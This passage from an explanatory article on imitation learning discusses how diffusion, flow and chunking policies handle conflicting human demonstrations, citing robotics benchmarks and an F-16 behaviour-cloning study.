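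When Zhao and colleagues removed the hidden variable *z* from ACT, its success rate after training on human demonstrations fell from 35.3 to 2 per cent. Removing it made almost no difference when the demonstrations came from a scripted program. One possible explanation is that *z* accounts for human variation during training, so the policy doesn't have to average over it. Datres and colleagues cast doubt on this, because they calculate that ACT's default *β* of 10 probably leaves only one strategy. One person supplied all the human demonstrations, so the test didn't cover differences between people.

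A demonstrator's style normally lasts longer than a few actions, so the method in *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) gives each whole trajectory one style code. On the 1992 data, such a code might separate the pilot who held altitude with the throttle from the two who used the elevator, while a single policy learned what all three had in common. The 1992 team knew who flew each flight, so they could also have given the learning program the pilot's number as an extra input.

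### How a diffusion policy chooses an action

A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action, in the same way that many image generators turn noise into a picture. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, trained theirs by repeating four steps:

1. Take a state *O* and the action *A⁰* that a person took in it.
2. Choose a noise level *k* at random and add noise *ε* of that size to the action.
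3. Give the network the state, the noisy action and the noise level, and have it estimate the noise.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error, *‖ε − ε_θ(O, A⁰ + ε, k)‖²*, where *ε_θ* is its estimate.

When the robot is working, the policy starts from a random number and repeatedly removes some of the estimated noise:

*Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k) + new noise)*

The numbers *α* and *γ* set the size of each step. After the last step, what remains is the action.

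The mast example shows how this method avoids the average. Suppose half the recorded turns are 20° left (−20°) and half are 20° right (20°). For simplicity, the network is perfect, and the policy takes only four steps and adds no new noise. The noise has a standard deviation that starts at 40° and halves at each later step. The first random draw is 12°.

| Step | Current turn | Estimated noise | Share removed | New turn |
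|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0° | 9.0° | half | 7.5° |
| 2 | 7.5° | 0.3° | half | 7.3° |
| 3 | 7.3° | −10.6° | half | 12.6° |
| 4 | 12.6° | −7.4° | all | 20.0° |

At step 1 the noise is so large that 12° could have come from either turn. The network's best estimate of the original turn is 3° (12 minus 9), which is close to the mean of the two turns and would hit the mast. By step 3 the noise is small enough that 7.3° probably came from a right turn, and the estimate rises to about 18°. A first draw of −12° would have ended at −20°. Like older networks, this one minimises squared error, but it averages over both turns only while the noise is large, and the later steps correct the result.

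A first draw very close to zero can still produce too small a turn. In this example, about 1 per cent of draws lead to a turn of less than 10° in either direction. Smaller steps would reduce that share, but a real network cannot switch from left to right as sharply as a perfect one. Datres and colleagues proved that a policy of this kind can give substantial probability to many widely separated actions only if a small change in the starting noise can cause a large change in the action.

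The same trade-off appeared in simulations. The policy succeeded almost every time with two or four possible routes. With 16 routes, it switched less sharply and succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts, although it had learned nearly all the routes. More routes also make the task harder in other ways, so the smoother switching may not account for the whole drop.

A flow policy works similarly, but it learns the direction from noise to action. If *z* is the noise and *a* the recorded action, the network is given points between them, *ta + (1 − t)z*, and learns to predict *a − z*. To choose an action, the policy starts from random noise and moves in small steps along the predicted direction.

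### Predicting several actions at once

A policy that chooses at random at each step could keep switching strategy. If it were equally likely to choose left or right of the mast each time, the chance that ten choices in a row would agree is one in 512. The choice becomes easier once the aircraft is clearly to one side, but by then the aircraft may be too close to the mast.

Action chunking reduces the problem. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy predicts again. In one of Chi and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go round it on either side. Their diffusion policy used both sides about equally over many runs but kept to one side within each run. An earlier method that predicted one action at a time failed to settle on a side.

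Chunking also helps with actions that depend on what the person was already doing. When Zalar balanced the pole, for example, he tended to continue a push once he had started it, and a chunk can contain the whole push. Similarly, if a person pauses for a second and the state doesn't change, a policy that predicts one action at a time may learn to stay still indefinitely, whereas a chunk can include the moment the person starts moving again.

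Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of chunk length on two simulated tasks, using scripted and human demonstrations. The average success rate rose from 1 per cent with single actions to 44 per cent with chunks of 100 actions, which last two seconds on their robot. The rate fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400. Chunking also improved two simpler methods, so the benefit doesn't depend on a hidden variable.

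Carrying out actions in chunks slows a policy's reactions. A policy that carries out a two-second chunk without new observations cannot correct for a gust until the chunk ends, and an aircraft at 100 knots covers about 340 feet (100 metres) in that time. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight actions before predicting again worked best for most of their tasks.

ACT predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions for each moment. This lets it react sooner, and it raised success by a further 3.3 percentage points. If the predictions came from different strategies, averaging them could again steer the aircraft into the mast. Setting *z* to zero makes that less likely.

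### One skilled operator or several of mixed skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced robomimic, a set of tasks and recordings that researchers still use. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. For most tasks, six other operators recorded 50 each. Two of the six were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced.

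The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for two simulated tasks. In Square, a robot picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them and put it in a bin. One network used only the current state, and the other also used stored information about earlier states.

| Task | Demonstrators | Present state only | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
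| Square | One skilled | 79 | 84 |
| Square | Six of mixed skill | 53 | 78 |
| Transport | One skilled | 17 | 71 |
| Transport | Six of mixed skill | 11 | 65 |

The six operators' data gave worse results despite including 100 more demonstrations. In Square, giving the network memory removed most of the difference, perhaps because the earlier states showed which strategy the operator was following. This network also used a mixture of distributions. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single action, the network's success rate on the six operators' Transport data fell by more than half.

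They also trained networks on 100 Square demonstrations from the two best of the six operators. The network with memory succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, and the network without memory in 59 per cent. Adding 100 demonstrations from the two worst operators raised the success rate of the network with memory to 73 per cent but lowered that of the other to 47 per cent.

The network with memory succeeded 74 per cent of the time when trained on 200 demonstrations from the four better operators, and 84 per cent when trained on 200 from the single expert. This comparison is fairer, but two of the four operators were less skilled, so the ten-point gap could reflect their mistakes as well as differences in method. Isolating the effect of method would require several equally skilled operators. All these success rates are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the version of the network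 that did best in simulated tests during training.

Chi and colleagues later trained diffusion policies on the same recordings. One of their designs succeeded in 82 per cent of Transport attempts with the single expert's data and 46 per cent with the six operators' data, while a mixture network scored 47 and 20 per cent. These figures are averages over the last ten saved versions of each network. The diffusion policy still did much worse with the six operators' data than with the expert's. Some of its lead over the mixture network may come from other differences, since it commanded positions while the mixture network commanded speeds.

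### How much variety helps?

Robomimic's groups differed in both skill and method. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, separated the two by having a motion-planning program supply the demonstrations. It made a simulated robot arm take detours of different sizes on the way to an object, either always in one direction or in many directions. They trained policies on 100 to 1,000 of these demonstrations and measured the variety in the shapes of the paths with

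*H_G = ln d + ln V*

where *V* is the total variance of the shapes, after allowing for the object's position and the length of the movement, and *d* is the effective number of independent ways in which they vary.

Success typically rose with variety in the demonstrations at first and then fell. A little variety teaches the policy to reach the object from more places, but too much leaves it without a clear route to follow. The best amount was smaller when the policy had more data or an easier task. For π0.5, a large model already trained on many robot tasks, extra variety mostly lowered success. Luo and colleagues found the same rise and fall on real robots.

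The measure uses only variances, which is a weakness for data like the 1992 pilots'. A set of paths that bend either 20° left or 20° right can score the same as a set spread evenly between about 35° left and 35° right, but averaging is far more dangerous in the first set, where nobody flew straight ahead. Similarly, large detours in a single direction scored 2.997, almost the same as small detours in random directions (3.016).

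*DiscoDemo* (2026) reports that variety clearly helped when a reinforcement learning program generated the demonstrations. Without a reward for variety, the program often found one direct solution. A robot trained on that solution was fast when it succeeded, but had little to guide it once it went off course. Rewarding variety produced the highest success rates, with times close to the fastest. The robot's policy was a version of π0.5, which mostly did worse with variety in Luo and colleagues' tests. The kind of variety may explain the difference, because the *DiscoDemo* program kept its solutions short, while Luo and colleagues added detours.

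People also work at different speeds. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) finds that differences in speed between experts harm learning, and reports substantial gains from a method that corrects for them. The correction does not remove pointless pauses, and it does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. Flying is probably closer to table tennis, because the right moment to level off depends on how fast the aircraft is climbing.

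Collecting more data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the tests in *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often failed to rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. One suggested reason is that the extra demonstrations add variety to the paths.

Demonstrations can also seem inconsistent because the operator and the policy have different information. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) makes this point about people operating robot hands. If they rely on a visual cue that the policy does not receive, a consistent method can look erratic in the data. The same problem arose when the 1992 pilots steered by scenery that was missing from the log.

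Some researchers let each operator correct the robot while it works, as in DAgger. In *I3L* (2026), three operators of differing experience each supervised a robot hanging up a mug for 75 attempts over three rounds. The share of time they spent in control, counted from the start, fell from 16.1 to 11.8 per cent for one operator, from 34.6 to 19.9 per cent for another and from 16.4 to 14.7 per cent for the third. The method therefore helped all three, but each operator was measured separately, so the results do not show what would happen if the robot learned from all three together.

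### Do diffusion and flow policies win because they represent several actions?

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies with regression policies, which give one action per state and minimise squared error, on 28 common benchmarks. Both kinds used the same network designs, which was often not the case in earlier comparisons. The flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a few tasks, which required high precision.

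The researchers then looked for signs that the flow policies were choosing between strategies. When they drew many actions for a state in which two routes were equally good, the actions formed a single cluster. They also replaced the policy's single randomly drawn action with the mean of 64 draws. Success on the T-shaped block fell only from 97 to 95 per cent, and on hanging up a tool from 80 to 76 per cent. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the mean should have done much worse.

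Pan and colleagues also trained both kinds of policy on demonstrations from a program that always gives the same action in the same state. The flow policy scored 72 per cent and the other 64, compared with 78 and 58 on the original human demonstrations. The researchers call this a slight narrowing, but the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, which suggests that human variation caused a good part of the original gap. That variation need not have been a choice between strategies, because the program also had none of the human operators' pauses and random errors.

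To find out what else might explain the advantage, they built a policy that gives only one action per state but works in two steps. It makes a first guess, then takes 0.9 times that guess as an input and predicts the action again. During training, the second step receives 0.9 times the recorded action plus a little noise. This policy essentially matched the flow policies. On one part of the LIBERO robot benchmark, for example, it succeeded in 82.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 81.6 for flow and 78.0 for regression. Removing either the noise or the second step eliminated its advantage.

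Pan and colleagues suggest that working in steps keeps the policy's actions close to those the expert took in similar states, even when the robot is off course. They could not explain why it has this effect.

They also suggest why averaging rarely lowers scores on the benchmarks. A camera image contains so many numbers that two demonstrations almost never share exactly the same state, so a regression network can learn to go left in one image and right in a slightly different one without averaging the two. In a simulated kitchen where people had done the jobs in different orders, regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did.

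Datres and colleagues tested the benchmarks by estimating how many distinct sequences of 30 actions followed similar states. A value of 1 means people always did much the same thing.

| Recordings | Estimated number of strategies |
|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 1.01 |
| LIBERO | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.07 |
| Pushing blocks | 1.16 |
| Kitchen | 1.23 |
| Grasping tissue, two ways | 2.27 |

They recorded the tissue data themselves with a real surgical robot, deliberately using two ways of grasping. The regression policy averaged the two and never succeeded. Averaging is therefore still dangerous when demonstrations really conflict, and Pan and colleagues' results show mainly that the usual benchmarks contain little conflict. Another policy learned only one of the two ways and succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, so a policy can sometimes settle on one good action without learning the alternatives.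 The 1992 team had done something similar by training each clone on one pilot.

If ordinary recordings seldom show two actions from the same state, an experimenter can collect them deliberately. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes returning to the same state and asking the demonstrator again, to record several actions from it. This is easy if the demonstrator is a program. A pilot could also do it in a simulator that restores a saved moment of the flight, though the pilot might remember the previous action.

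Real choices may arise only at certain moments, such as when the aircraft first approaches the mast. The policy in *MARS Policy* (2026) therefore chooses at random at those moments and gives a single action otherwise, which makes it faster to train.

### Cloning an F-16 manoeuvre in 2026

Some recent flight clones still learn one action per state. Guevarra, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Flight Training with AI to Efficiently Train Pilots*, trained one with squared error on 25 half-minute recordings of straight and level flight. They used it as a tutor that alerts students when their pitch or roll commands differ from its own by more than a set amount. If the clone regains lost height by pulling back on the stick, the tutor may alert a student who correctly opens the throttle instead.

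*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, a Brazilian study, used 30 simulator recordings of one pilot flying an F-16 manoeuvre. The researchers kept 30 per cent of the recordings for testing and trained three kinds of network to predict the pilot's pitch, roll and throttle commands. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which took a single frame as input. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, were recurrent networks, which have a memory, and took five successive frames.

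Each network received either seven basic readings, such as altitude and distance to the target, or 16 readings that also included speeds, rates of rotation and accelerations. The researchers scored the predictions with

*R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²*

where *a* is the pilot's command, *â* the prediction and *ā* the average command. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The table also gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake. Both figures are averages over the three commands and five training runs.

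| Network | R², 7 readings | R², 16 readings | Error, 7 readings | Error, 16 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.323 | 0.726 | 8.85 | 1.98 |
| LSTM | 0.672 | 0.970 | 8.71 | 1.74 |
| GRU | 0.670 | 0.971 | 8.70 | 1.74 |

Memory helped most when the speeds were missing, because a network can estimate the aircraft's climb rate from successive altitudes. With seven readings, however, the recurrent networks doubled the R² score but hardly reduced the error. The three commands have different scales, so the one with the largest numbers can dominate the average error.

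The best network was most accurate on roll. It slightly underestimated the largest pitch movements, which could happen if it averaged flights in which the pilot pulled at slightly different moments. Its throttle errors came mainly at sudden changes.

The researchers also generated artificial flights from the 30 real ones. Adding 60 of these raised the MLP's R² from 0.323 to 0.455 when it had seven readings. With 16 readings, the artificial flights made all three networks worse, and adding 150 lowered the MLP's R² from 0.726 to 0.397.

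These scores measure predictions on recorded flights, and the study reports no flights by the clones. As the failure of Lee's drone clone showed, accurate predictions are weak evidence that a network could fly the manoeuvre.

The study also does not test differences between pilots, because one person flew every recording. Its networks output a single value for each command, so if a second pilot rolled into the dive earlier, a network trained on both pilots' flights might average the two rolls, unless the previous five frames showed who was flying. The researchers list flights from more pilots as future work.
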